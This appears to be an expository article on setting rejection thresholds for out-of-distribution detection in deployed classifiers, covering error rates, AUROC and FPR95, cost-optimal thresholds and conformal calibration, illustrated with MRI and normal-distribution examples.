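# Setting a rejection threshold for out-of-distribution inputs to a deployed classifier

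## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list, even when none of them is correct. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fit no class on the list, so that the system can withhold the classifier's answer and pass the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to 2017 and treats anomaly detection, novelty detection and open set recognition as closely related problems. In most detectors, a scoring function gives each input a number for how familiar it looks, and a threshold on that number determines whether the system uses the classifier's answer or rejects the input.

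In a typical case from medical imaging, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a network to tell MRI brain scans of cognitively normal people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. They then gave it scans with stroke lesions and brain tumours, and even scans of hearts and abdomens. Neither label fits a stroke, but the network still returns one of the two. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, start from almost the same example. They write that a hospital would want a human expert to read the scan when the system is in doubt, because a wrong label on an unfamiliar disease does more harm than an unnecessary referral.

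### Which inputs are out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input belongs to one of the classes that the classifier learned in training, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, gives the example of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that include airplanes, birds and trucks. For this classifier, a photograph of an apple or a mountain is OOD.

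The definition concerns an input's class, so an odd-looking input can still be ID. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their classes. For example, a new MRI scanner can change every image without changing any patient's diagnosis. With X for the input and Y for its class, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a camera system that learned from daytime images and then runs at night. In hospitals, the usual causes are image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group, according to the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024).

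Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted inputs as ID, since a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector that rejects the photo makes an error. Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk work such as medical image classification, a cautious operator may prefer to reject anything that departs from the training data, whatever its class. It can also be hard to decide whether an input is ID. Gutbrod and colleagues used MRI scans as ID data and had CT scans of the same people. The labels "normal" and "Alzheimer's" still applied to the CT scans, but the researchers counted them as OOD because nobody could expect an MRI classifier to read them reliably. A deployer has to settle such cases before measuring any error rate, since rejecting the same scan is correct under one definition and an error under the other. Here, covariate-shifted inputs count as ID if they belong to a class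 the classifier was trained on.

### A score and a decision rule

The oldest common score comes almost free with the classifier. A neural network ends by computing one number per class, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability is the probability the network assigns to the class it returns. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using it as the score, reasoning that it tends to be higher for familiar inputs.

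The score is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the answer is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network for handwritten digits, the average maximum probability was 91%. This happens partly because the exponential in the formula magnifies small differences between the z values. The score could still rank inputs, since a real digit scored higher than a noise image in about 90% of random pairs in the same experiment. A detector needs only the ranking, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter until someone has to choose a threshold.

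The score can also fail to rank ID inputs above OOD ones, and no threshold can correct that. For the Alzheimer's classifier, Gutbrod and colleagues found that ID scans scored higher than the harder OOD scans, such as those of strokes and tumours, in only about 54% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. In a second test, on a classifier of surgical instruments, the mean probability for the answer "grasper" when the classifier gave it was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from a different kind of operation.

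Write s(x) for the score of input x, with higher values meaning more like ID data, and t for the threshold. The decision rule is:

accept x if s(x) > t; reject x if s(x) ≤ t

Accepting an input means using the classifier's answer, and rejecting it means sending the input elsewhere, in the hospital's case to a doctor. Some papers instead define the score as a measure of strangeness, so the inputs to reject are those with high scores. Multiplying by −1 converts one form to the other.

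Two errors can follow. The false acceptance rate is the share of OOD inputs that the rule accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of ID inputs that it rejects. Let F_ID(t) be the share of ID scores at or below t, and F_OOD(t) the same for OOD scores (these are the cumulative distribution functions of the two groups). Then:

false rejection rate at t = F_ID(t)

false acceptance rate at t = 1 − F_OOD(t)

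In the hospital, a false acceptance occurs when the rule accepts a stroke patient's scan and the classifier labels it "normal". A false rejection occurs when the rule sends a doctor an ordinary scan that the classifier could have handled. Raising t can only lower the false acceptance rate and raise the false rejection rate, so every threshold balances one against the other. Neither rate includes the classifier's mistakes on scans that the rule correctly accepts, such as an Alzheimer's patient's scan labeled "normal". Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting these misclassifications as a separate problem, though they use the same score for both.

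### A running example

Suppose that ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that OOD scores follow a normal distribution with mean −2.33 and the same standard deviation. Raw softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot follow these distributions, but they could after being transformed to another scale. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves both error rates unchanged, provided the threshold is transformed too. Vishwakarma and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar pair of curves, four standard deviations apart. The curves here are only 2.33 apart, so they overlap more and the choice of threshold matters more.

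The threshold t = −1.645 is 1.645 standard deviations below the ID mean. A normal distribution has 5% of its mass below that point, so the rule rejects 5% of ID inputs. The same threshold is 0.685 standard deviations above the OOD mean, so the rule accepts the OOD inputs that score above it, which are about 25% of the total.

### What "false positive" means

Other papers use different names for these two errors, and "false positive" can mean either one, depending on which class the author treats as positive. Many OOD papers treat ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Vishwakarma and colleagues follow this convention, and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) gives the formulas. Statisticians who treat detection as a hypothesis test start by assuming that an input is normal and look for evidence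 against that assumption. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use "false positive rate" to mean the probability of reporting a true inlier as an outlier, which is the false rejection rate. Balachandran (2026) uses the term in the same sense in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on images of plant disease, uses the less ambiguous term "false alarm rate" for ID inputs that the detector flags.

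| Outcome | In symbols | Value at t = −1.645 | Name if ID is positive | Name if OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID input accepted | 1 − F_ID(t) | 95% | true positive | true negative |
| ID input rejected | F_ID(t) | 5% | false negative | false positive |
| OOD input accepted | 1 − F_OOD(t) | 25% | false positive | false negative |
| OOD input rejected | F_OOD(t) | 75% | true negative | true positive |

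Keeping the false positive rate below 5% can thus protect patients with unfamiliar diseases or spare doctors needless work, depending on which inputs count as positive. In the running example, t = −1.645 meets the limit under one definition, but under the other the false positive rate is five times the limit.

### The ROC curve, AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually compare scores without choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted, 1 − F_ID(t), against the share of OOD inputs accepted, 1 − F_OOD(t), for every possible t. As t falls, the curve runs from the bottom left corner, where no inputs are accepted, to the top right, where all are. A good score produces a curve that climbs steeply, because lowering t admits most ID inputs before it admits many OOD ones. In the running example, the threshold of −1.645 gives the point at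 25% on the horizontal axis and 95% on the vertical.

AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input:

AUROC = P(S_ID > S_OOD)

If the threshold is set at the score of one OOD input, the height of the curve there is the share of ID inputs that outscore it. The area under the curve averages that height over all OOD inputs, so the AUROC is the probability that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input. A score that carries no information gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the running example, the difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score is normal with mean 2.33 and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(2.33/√2) ≈ 0.95, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This figure is realistic, since Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 95% for the maximum softmax probability with CIFAR-10 as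 ID data and photographs of scenes as OOD data.

FPR95 reports one point of the curve. It is the false acceptance rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs:

FPR95 = 1 − F_OOD(t₉₅), where F_ID(t₉₅) = 0.05

In the running example, t₉₅ is −1.645 and FPR95 is about 25%. Some papers report the complement of FPR95, which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches at the same threshold. For example, in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) report 14.0% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on one set of scene photographs, which is an FPR95 of 86%.

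Swapping the positive class does not change AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because reversing both the scores and the labels keeps every correctly ordered pair in the right order. It can change FPR95. If OOD is the positive class, "95% true positives" means rejecting 95% of OOD inputs, which in the running example requires t = −0.685 and rejects 25% of ID inputs. FPR95 is again 25%, but only because the two distributions have equal spread. At this threshold, the system gives doctors five times as many false alarms as before and misses a fifth as many unfamiliar scans.

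Benchmarks disagree about which class is positive. The first version of *OpenOOD* (2022) takes ID as positive and version 1.5 takes OOD as positive, yet both report FPR@95. Gutbrod and colleagues take OOD as positive but define FPR@95 at the point where 95% of ID data are correctly classified. Taken literally, these definitions fix the false positive rate at 5% for every method. It is worth checking the code that produced FPR@95 figures before comparing them across papers.

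### What a deployer can observe

AUROC and FPR95 both require inputs with known ID or OOD status. A deployed classifier receives a stream, an unlabelled mixture of the two. Write π for the OOD share, the fraction of the stream that is OOD. *Medix* (2025) uses the same notation and calls the mixture the Huber contamination model, after the statistician Peter Huber. For scores, it gives:

F_stream(t) = (1 − π) F_ID(t) + π F_OOD(t)

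The left-hand side is the share of all traffic that the rule rejects at threshold t. The first term on the right is the share from false rejections, and the second is the share from OOD inputs that the rule catches. The running example doesn't specify π, but if it is 10%, then 900 of every 1,000 scans are ID and 100 are OOD. At t = −1.645, the rule sends 45 ID scans and about 75 OOD scans to a doctor, for a total of about 120 referrals, or 12% of the stream. The remaining 25 or so OOD scans receive a label that cannot be right.

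Values of π vary widely. Balachandran tested streams with OOD shares from 1% to 50%, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* assumed roughly equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs. The equation also doesn't account for the order in which inputs arrive. In some of Balachandran's streams, OOD inputs come in bursts, as they might when a clinic starts sending a new kind of scan. The OOD share over a short window can then be far from its long-run value.

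The deployer can measure F_stream by scoring unlabelled traffic and counting the rejections, and F_ID by doing the same with examples of the known classes that were not used in training. The other two quantities, π and F_OOD, determine how many OOD inputs are accepted, but they are not directly observable. At any single threshold, many pairs of values for them satisfy the equation. For example, if 12% of the stream is rejected and F_ID(t) is 5%, the OOD share could be 10% with the rule rejecting 75% of OOD inputs, or 20% with the rule rejecting 40%. The false acceptance rate is 25% in the first case and 60% in the second. The best threshold also depends on π and on how harmful each kind of error is.

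Even F_ID is accurate only to the extent that the held-out data match the ID inputs now arriving. Suppose that a new scanner lowers every ID score in the running example by 0.47 and that no OOD input ever arrives. The rule at t = −1.645 again rejects 12% of the stream, but now every rejection is false. The full distribution of scores would still differ from that of the mixture, so a careful observer might tell the two cases apart. Balachandran constructs two situations where this is impossible. In one, the ID data drift harmlessly, and in the other, OOD inputs look exactly like the least typical ID inputs. The unlabelled streams are identical, so any procedure that uses only the stream must behave the same way in both.

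## Why a high AUROC does not supply a threshold

Before deployment, developers often have labelled in-distribution and OOD inputs, at least from public benchmarks, and can measure an AUROC. A hospital that reads "AUROC 0.95" in a detector's documentation still has to enter a threshold, and it cannot work one out from the 0.95. AUROC does not depend on the scale of the detector's scores, the share of inputs that are OOD, or the relative harm of accepting an OOD input and rejecting an in-distribution one.

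### AUROC depends only on the order of the scores

Replacing every score s with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function, changes the threshold from t to g(t) but leaves the AUROC the same. This is because AUROC is the probability that S_ID > S_OOD, and g(S_ID) > g(S_OOD) exactly when S_ID > S_OOD. In the running example, the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) maps all scores to the range from 0 to 1 and changes the threshold from −1.645 to 0.162, but the AUROC is 0.95 on either scale.

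This causes trouble when the scale of the scores changes but the threshold isn't updated. Suppose a software update doubles every score. AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but a threshold left at −1.645 would be equivalent to −0.82 on the old scale, so the system would reject about 21% of ID inputs instead of 5%.

Even a perfect AUROC does not determine the threshold. An AUROC of 1 means that every ID input scores higher than every OOD input, so at least one threshold makes no errors. *Bounded AUKS* (2026), which proposes a new metric for anomaly detection, points out that the range of such thresholds can be wide or negligibly small. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on OOD detection in graph data, describes AUROC and FPR95 as convenient because they avoid the need to select a threshold. This is convenient for researchers comparing methods, but a deployer still has to select a threshold.

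### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose that a false rejection costs c_FR, a false acceptance costs c_FA, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost per input at threshold t is

C(t) = (1 − π) c_FR F_ID(t) + π c_FA (1 − F_OOD(t))

Write p_ID(s) and p_OOD(s) for the densities of ID and OOD scores at s. Raising the threshold past s means rejecting the inputs that score there. The extra false rejections cost (1 − π) c_FR p_ID(s), and the avoided false acceptances save π c_FA p_OOD(s). The change pays if the saving is larger than the cost, so the cheapest rule rejects an input with score s when

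p_OOD(s) / p_ID(s) > (1 − π) c_FR / (π c_FA)

The rule rejects an input when its probability of being OOD, given its score, exceeds c_FR / (c_FR + c_FA), where c_FR is the loss from a false rejection and c_FA is the loss from a false acceptance. If the two losses are equal, this threshold is one half. If a false acceptance is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 1/21, and the rule rejects even some inputs that are probably in-distribution. If a doctor's time on a correctly rejected scan also matters, c_FA should be the harm avoided by rejecting the scan minus the value of that time.

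In the running example, the density ratio at s is exp(−2.33s − 2.714). Writing K for the right-hand side of the rule and solving for the score at which the two sides are equal gives

t = −1.165 − ln(K) / 2.33

| OOD share π | Cost of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection | Best t | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1.17 | 12% | 12% |
| 5% | 1 | −2.43 | 0.8% | 54% |
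| 5% | 20 | −1.14 | 13% | 12% |

The AUROC is 0.95 in every row. When OOD inputs become rare and both kinds of error still count as equally bad, the best threshold drops so far that the system accepts more than half of the OOD inputs. Counting a false acceptance as 20 times as bad as a false rejection almost exactly cancels the 19-to-1 majority of ID inputs and brings the threshold back to about its original value.

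The FPR95 threshold of −1.645 can be worse than having no detector. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans are OOD and both kinds of error count equally. The system makes about 60 errors at −1.645, mostly false rejections, compared with 50 if it accepts every scan and about 34 at the best threshold. If a false acceptance instead counts 20 times as much as a false rejection, accepting every scan is by far the worst of the three.

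*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule of the same form for whole inputs rather than scores. The optimal detector rejects an input when the ratio of its OOD density to its ID density exceeds a constant, which depends on the costs, the share of inputs the operator can tolerate rejecting, and the OOD share. Ordering inputs by this ratio also maximises AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes, so a detector with an excellent AUROC may order inputs almost exactly as the ratio does. But the cost rule depends on the ratio's value, which an increasing transformation can change without changing the order.

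A single threshold is the best rule only if the density ratio falls steadily as the score rises. It does in the running example because the two curves have equal spread. If the OOD scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the ratio would rise again at the top of the scale. If OOD and in-distribution inputs were also equally common, and both kinds of error equally harmful, the best rule would reject inputs scoring below about −1.29 or above about 2.84.

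### How often a rejection is right

The OOD share also determines how much a rejection tells the doctor who receives it. Among rejected inputs, the fraction that are truly OOD is

π F_OOD(t) / (π F_OOD(t) + (1 − π) F_ID(t))

Two hospitals can use the same detector and threshold, with the same AUROC, and still differ widely in how many of their rejected scans are OOD. With t at −1.645, the rule rejects 75% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. At a hospital where 1% of scans are OOD, it rejects about 75 OOD scans and 495 ID scans out of every 10,000, so about 13% of the scans referred to a doctor are OOD. At a hospital where 10% are OOD, as in the earlier example, 75 of 120 referrals are OOD, or about 63%. Doctors at the first hospital may start to skim referrals, because about seven in eight are ordinary scans.

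A better score helps the first hospital little if the threshold still rejects 5% of ID scans. Even a detector that caught all 100 OOD scans would also reject 495 ID scans, so only 17% of its rejections would be correct. With the existing score, lowering the threshold to −2.43 makes 38% of rejections correct, but the system then catches 46 of the 100 OOD scans instead of 75.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the costs. Under the cost rule, −1.645 is the best threshold for an OOD share of 1% only if a false acceptance costs about 32 times as much as a false rejection. For a share of 10%, the ratio is about 3. An operator who adopts the 95% convention without considering costs is therefore still assuming a cost ratio, which differs between hospitals because their OOD shares differ.

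*What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, and recommends also reporting AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. If OOD is the positive class, precision is the fraction computed above. AUPR depends on the OOD share of the test set, so a figure from a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images does not carry over to a stream where 1% are OOD.

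### What AUROC does measure

AUROC has a respectable interpretation in terms of cost, provided that the operator sets thresholds in a particular way. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, start from the observation that a score has no expected loss until someone specifies how the threshold will follow from the circumstances. Let c = c_FA / (c_FA + c_FR), and scale the two costs so that they add up to 2. In what they call the rate-driven method, the operator rejects a share c of all inputs, so more costly false acceptances lead to more rejections. If every value of c from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then

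expected loss = π(1 − π)(1 − 2·AUROC) + 1/3

If the operator instead picks the rejected share at random, the last term is 1/2. AUROC appears because picking a random share amounts to setting the threshold at the score of a random input. On average, the rule then rejects a share 1 − AUROC of the ID inputs if that input is OOD, and a share AUROC of the OOD inputs if it is ID.

For a fixed π, the detector with the higher AUROC has the lower expected loss. This result assumes that thresholds are set by the rejected share and that nothing is known about c. It doesn't show that the rate-driven method suits any particular stream. In the running example with π = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.108, close to the 0.088 an operator could reach by choosing the best threshold for each c. With π = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.291, while accepting every input would give a loss of only 0.05. The loss is so much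 higher because the method rejects half the stream on average, even though 95% of the stream is ID.

Changing how thresholds are set can reverse the ranking of two models. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors compare a naive Bayes classifier with a decision tree on the same data. Both output a number between 0 and 1, and the losses below are averages over all values of c:

| How the threshold is set | Naive Bayes (AUROC 0.79) | Decision tree (AUROC 0.67) |
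|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that a share c falls in the positive class | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks better, but its outputs are poor as probabilities. It wins only when the threshold depends on ranks.

Comparing detectors by AUROC, the usual practice, is reasonable when nobody knows where they will run. A detector's developers cannot know what share of each operator's inputs will be OOD or how much harm each kind of error will do, and a comparison at one threshold would favour whichever detector happened to suit it. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, that detector is at least as good whatever the OOD share and the harm from each kind of error. AUROC can mislead when the curves cross, because one detector may be better at low false rejection rates and the other at high ones.

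The choice of metric often makes little difference to which detector wins. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 scores in 48 settings, using a metric that, like AUROC, covers all thresholds. In 83% of the settings, the winner under that metric was also in the leading group under FPR95. This agreement is partly due to the larger size of the FPR95 groups, which averaged 4.1 members, compared with 2.5 under the other metric.

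Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, found similar agreement outside image classification. They tested eight detectors on a program that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft, and introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine. Their version of FPR95 is the share of normal moments flagged when the detector catches 95% of faulty ones. The same detector ranked best on FPR95 and AUROC for eight of the nine faults. The exception was a fault that distorted the craft's motion only when it fired its main engine. A detector based on predicting the next state had the better AUROC, 0.64 against 0.49, while one based on recent patterns in the data had the better FPR95, 76% against 88%. Neither detected this fault well, so the disagreement matters less than it might. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), which presents an agent for finding visual anomalies, reports another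 disagreement between the two measures. On a set of brain tumour scans, its method raised AUROC but also raised the false positive rate at 95% detection by 3 percentage points.

Mittag's team found a much larger gap between the detectors when they had to raise alarms at thresholds set in advance. The prediction-based detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.87, but after a fault began, it took on average 272 of the 334 remaining steps to raise its first alarm. The pattern-based detector, with an AUROC of 0.84, took 49 steps. The prediction-based detector's threshold was the highest strangeness score it had given to any held-out normal data, and most faulty moments scored below that. A lower threshold would have produced earlier alarms from the same scores, but also more false ones.

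### Benchmarks fit a new threshold to every dataset

A benchmark typically pairs one ID dataset with several OOD datasets and computes a separate AUROC for each pair. Each AUROC covers all thresholds, so a detector can score well on every pair even if no single threshold works for all of them. Suppose the running example gains a second kind of OOD input, with scores centred on −4. The detector's AUROC on these inputs is 0.998. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best threshold for them is −2, where both error rates are about 2%. At that threshold, however, the system accepts 37% of the original OOD inputs, whose best threshold is −1.17. A table of benchmark results would list AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.998 but would not show that the two kinds of input need different thresholds.

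FPR95 avoids part of this problem when ID is the positive class, because its threshold then depends only on ID data and is the same for every OOD set. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold changes with each set.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) argues that this way of testing does not match real use, where one threshold has to serve for every input. It also objects that the standard metrics ignore how far apart the scores lie. The paper shows score histograms for two imaginary detectors, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of house numbers as OOD data. Model 2 beats model 1 on all the standard metrics, but the paper suggests that a deployer might prefer model 1, because its ID and OOD scores are much more clearly separated and a somewhat misplaced threshold would do little harm.

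To measure this property, they propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC). It applies to scores between 0 and 1 on which higher means more like OOD data. For every threshold from 0 to 1, plot the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate, and take the area under each curve:

AUTC = (area under false rejection curve + area under false acceptance curve) / 2

An AUTC of 0 is ideal, and 0.5 means no separation. The first area equals the mean ID score, and the second equals one minus the mean OOD score. AUTC is therefore (1 − d)/2, where d is the mean OOD score minus the mean ID score. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors had already shown that, with equal numbers in both classes, this quantity is the expected loss of an operator who picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1.

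Humblot-Renaux et al. list three limitations of AUTC. It rewards scores near 0 and 1, which may be undesirable if the score should also serve as a probability. It gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, so they suggest reporting the area for each error separately or weighting the areas by the severity of the error. It also changes when the scores are transformed.

The last limitation is serious because AUTC can change even when the available accept-or-reject rules do not. In the running example, an S-shaped function centred on −1.165 can convert the scores to strangeness scores between 0 and 1. AUTC falls to about 0.12 if the curve is very steep and approaches 0.5 if it is almost flat. The AUROC is 0.95 in both cases, and both scales allow the same accept-or-reject rules. A wide gap protects an operator who chooses a threshold by eye or whose scores drift by a fixed amount,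 but not one who sets the threshold at a percentile of held-out scores, because that threshold moves with the transformation.

A related weakness is that AUTC averages over many thresholds that nobody would choose. *Bounded AUKS* addresses this with a metric that also measures the separation between the two score distributions, but only over a range of thresholds derived from normal data.

The researchers then tested two real detectors, ODIN and SNGP, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The "own threshold" column below gives the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally frequent on the OOD set being tested. For the shared threshold, they chose the value that equalizes the two rates on a separate OOD set, CIFAR-100, and kept it fixed.

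| Detector and OOD set | AUROC | Own threshold: both error rates | Shared threshold: false rejection rate | Shared threshold: false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.7% | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| ODIN, LSUN | 97.9% | 4.4% | 19.6% | 1.9% |
| ODIN, SVHN | 89.9% | 18.5% | 19.6% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, TinyImageNet | 97.4% | 8.4% | 16.2% | 3.2% |
| SNGP, LSUN | 99.1% | 5.0% | 16.2% | 0.9% |
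| SNGP, SVHN | 99.1% | 5.0% | 16.2% | 0.8% |

ODIN appears to reject fewer than 5% of familiar images with a threshold fitted to TinyImageNet. It rejects almost 20% with the shared threshold, which has to be stricter because CIFAR-100 resembles the training data more closely than TinyImageNet does.

The experiment gives weaker support to AUTC itself. Switching between this shared threshold and one that accepts 95% of ID images changed each detector's false acceptance rate most on the OOD set with its worst AUTC. That set also had its worst AUROC, so AUROC would have predicted this too. On TinyImageNet, ODIN had a worse AUTC than SNGP (0.34 against 0.26), but its false acceptance rate changed by about 4 percentage points and SNGP's by about 11. The paper leaves open whether better separation leads to more robust detection.

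Humblot-Renaux and colleagues give practical advice that does not depend on AUTC. They recommend reporting both error rates at one threshold, held constant across all OOD test sets. Researchers should choose that threshold using ID data or a separate OOD set that plays no part in the final test.

### Why in-distribution data cannot settle the question

The cost rule requires p_OOD, and a developer who has only ID data might hope that a clever enough algorithm could do without it. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no algorithm can do so in general. They consider a system that should reject OOD inputs and also ID inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. It has to accept at least a chosen share a of ID inputs, and subject to that it should minimise

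(1 − α) × (classifier's average loss on accepted ID inputs) + α × (false acceptance rate)

where α sets the relative importance of the two terms. The best rule adds the classifier's expected loss on the input to a multiple of the density ratio p_OOD/p_ID, and rejects the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. The multiple is αa/(1 − α), which the operator can calculate, but the threshold depends on both distributions.

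The theorem uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard notion of learnability in statistical theory. The problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough ID examples, comes within any chosen tolerance of the best rule with any chosen probability below 1. The number of examples may depend on the tolerance and the probability but not on the distributions. In the "distribution-free" setting, this guarantee has to hold for every ID distribution, every OOD distribution and every OOD share. Franc's team show that no such algorithm exists for any family of rules that contains at least two different ways of accepting and rejecting inputs, such as two candidate thresholds on one fixed score.

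Franc and his co-authors base their proof on an earlier impossibility result, which Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) present in extended form in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. That result concerns a problem in which each kind of error has a fixed penalty. Franc and his co-authors show that, for any instance of their own problem, one can choose penalties that make the same rule optimal in both problems, and that a nearly optimal rule for their problem is also nearly optimal under those penalties. An algorithm that could learn their problem could therefore learn the earlier one, which is impossible.

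In the running example, suppose the ID scores stay the same while the OOD scores centre on −2.33, −4 or +2.33. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule rejects scores below −1.17 in the first case, below −2 in the second and above 1.17 in the third. The ID data look the same in all three cases, so an algorithm given only ID data cannot determine which rule to return, however many examples it has. Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for learning a ranking with the best possible AUROC.

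The theorem concerns the worst case. A developer can still meet a target for the share of ID inputs that a rule accepts, because that share depends only on ID data. But ID data cannot guarantee a false acceptance rate close to the best achievable.

One way to obtain a threshold is to assume that a gap wider than some known distance separates ID from OOD inputs. Assuming only that they never overlap is not enough, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Their algorithm in effect accepts any input within the known distance of a training example, so the assumed gap supplies the threshold. The number of examples needed may still depend on the ID distribution, unless the ID inputs also occupy a region of limited size. Detection is also learnable when the distributions don't overlap and their densities are smooth enough.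 Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that properties like these may explain why detectors do well on benchmarks despite the pessimistic theory. The normal curves of the running example overlap everywhere, so they satisfy none of these separation assumptions.

Another way out is to collect more data. Franc's team use an unlabelled sample from the stream, which a deployed system can record as it runs. Dividing the stream's density by the ID density gives

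p_stream(x) / p_ID(x) = π p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x) + (1 − π)

A developer can estimate the left-hand side by training a model to tell stream inputs from known ID inputs, then use an estimate of π to calculate the density ratio. The discussion of expected-proportion rules covers the difficulties of estimating π. The method works only if no part of the OOD distribution is a copy of the ID distribution, because no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the copied part.

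With ImageNet photographs as ID data and a deliberately difficult set of similar images as OOD data, the method had an average combined risk of 6.4%, compared with 17.5% for the maximum softmax probability. The conditions favoured the method, because half of the unlabelled sample was OOD and came from the same source as the OOD test images. Even with this extra information, Franc and colleagues used labelled ID data to set the final threshold at the point where the system accepts the required share of ID inputs.

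## Setting the threshold from in-distribution data alone

Most operators have no OOD data and set the threshold by the share of ID inputs it accepts, as Franc's team did in their last step. Under this ID quantile rule, the operator chooses what share of ID inputs the system may reject, often 5%, and sets the threshold at the score that cuts off that share of a held-out ID sample. The rule controls the false rejection rate regardless of the detector's quality, but the false acceptance rate still depends on the detector.

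### The procedure

For a target false rejection rate α, the steps are:

1. Set aside n ID inputs that played no part in training the classifier or tuning the score. These are the calibration inputs.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by α and round down to a whole number, ℓ.
4. Use the ℓ-th lowest score as the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, ℓ is 50, so the threshold is the 50th lowest score.

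### The guarantee for a finite sample

The guarantee comes from conformal inference, a family of methods that judge a new observation by its rank among earlier ones. Bates and colleagues give each new input x a conformal p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means few calibration inputs look as unfamiliar as x. If no scores tie, rejecting x when p(x) ≤ α is equivalent to following the four steps above.

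If x is an ID input from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks among theirs. The p-value is therefore equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1, and the chance that it is α or less is ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α. For 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target, this is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. Because no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), a 5% target needs at least 19 calibration inputs, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

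This guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws only one and uses the threshold from that sample. Its actual false rejection rate is F_ID(t), where t is the ℓ-th lowest calibration score. Applying F_ID to an ID score gives a number that is uniform between 0 and 1, so F_ID(t) is the ℓ-th smallest of n uniform random numbers and follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. The table applies this to a 5% target, and its last column shows the false acceptance rates in the running example at the two ends of the range.

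| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Distribution of the false rejection rate | Central 95% of that distribution | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th lowest score | Beta(5, 96) | 1.6% to 9.9% | 42% to 15% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest score | Beta(50, 951) | 3.7% to 6.4% | 29% to 21% |
| 10,000 | 500th lowest score | Beta(500, 9,501) | 4.6% to 5.4% | 26% to 23% |

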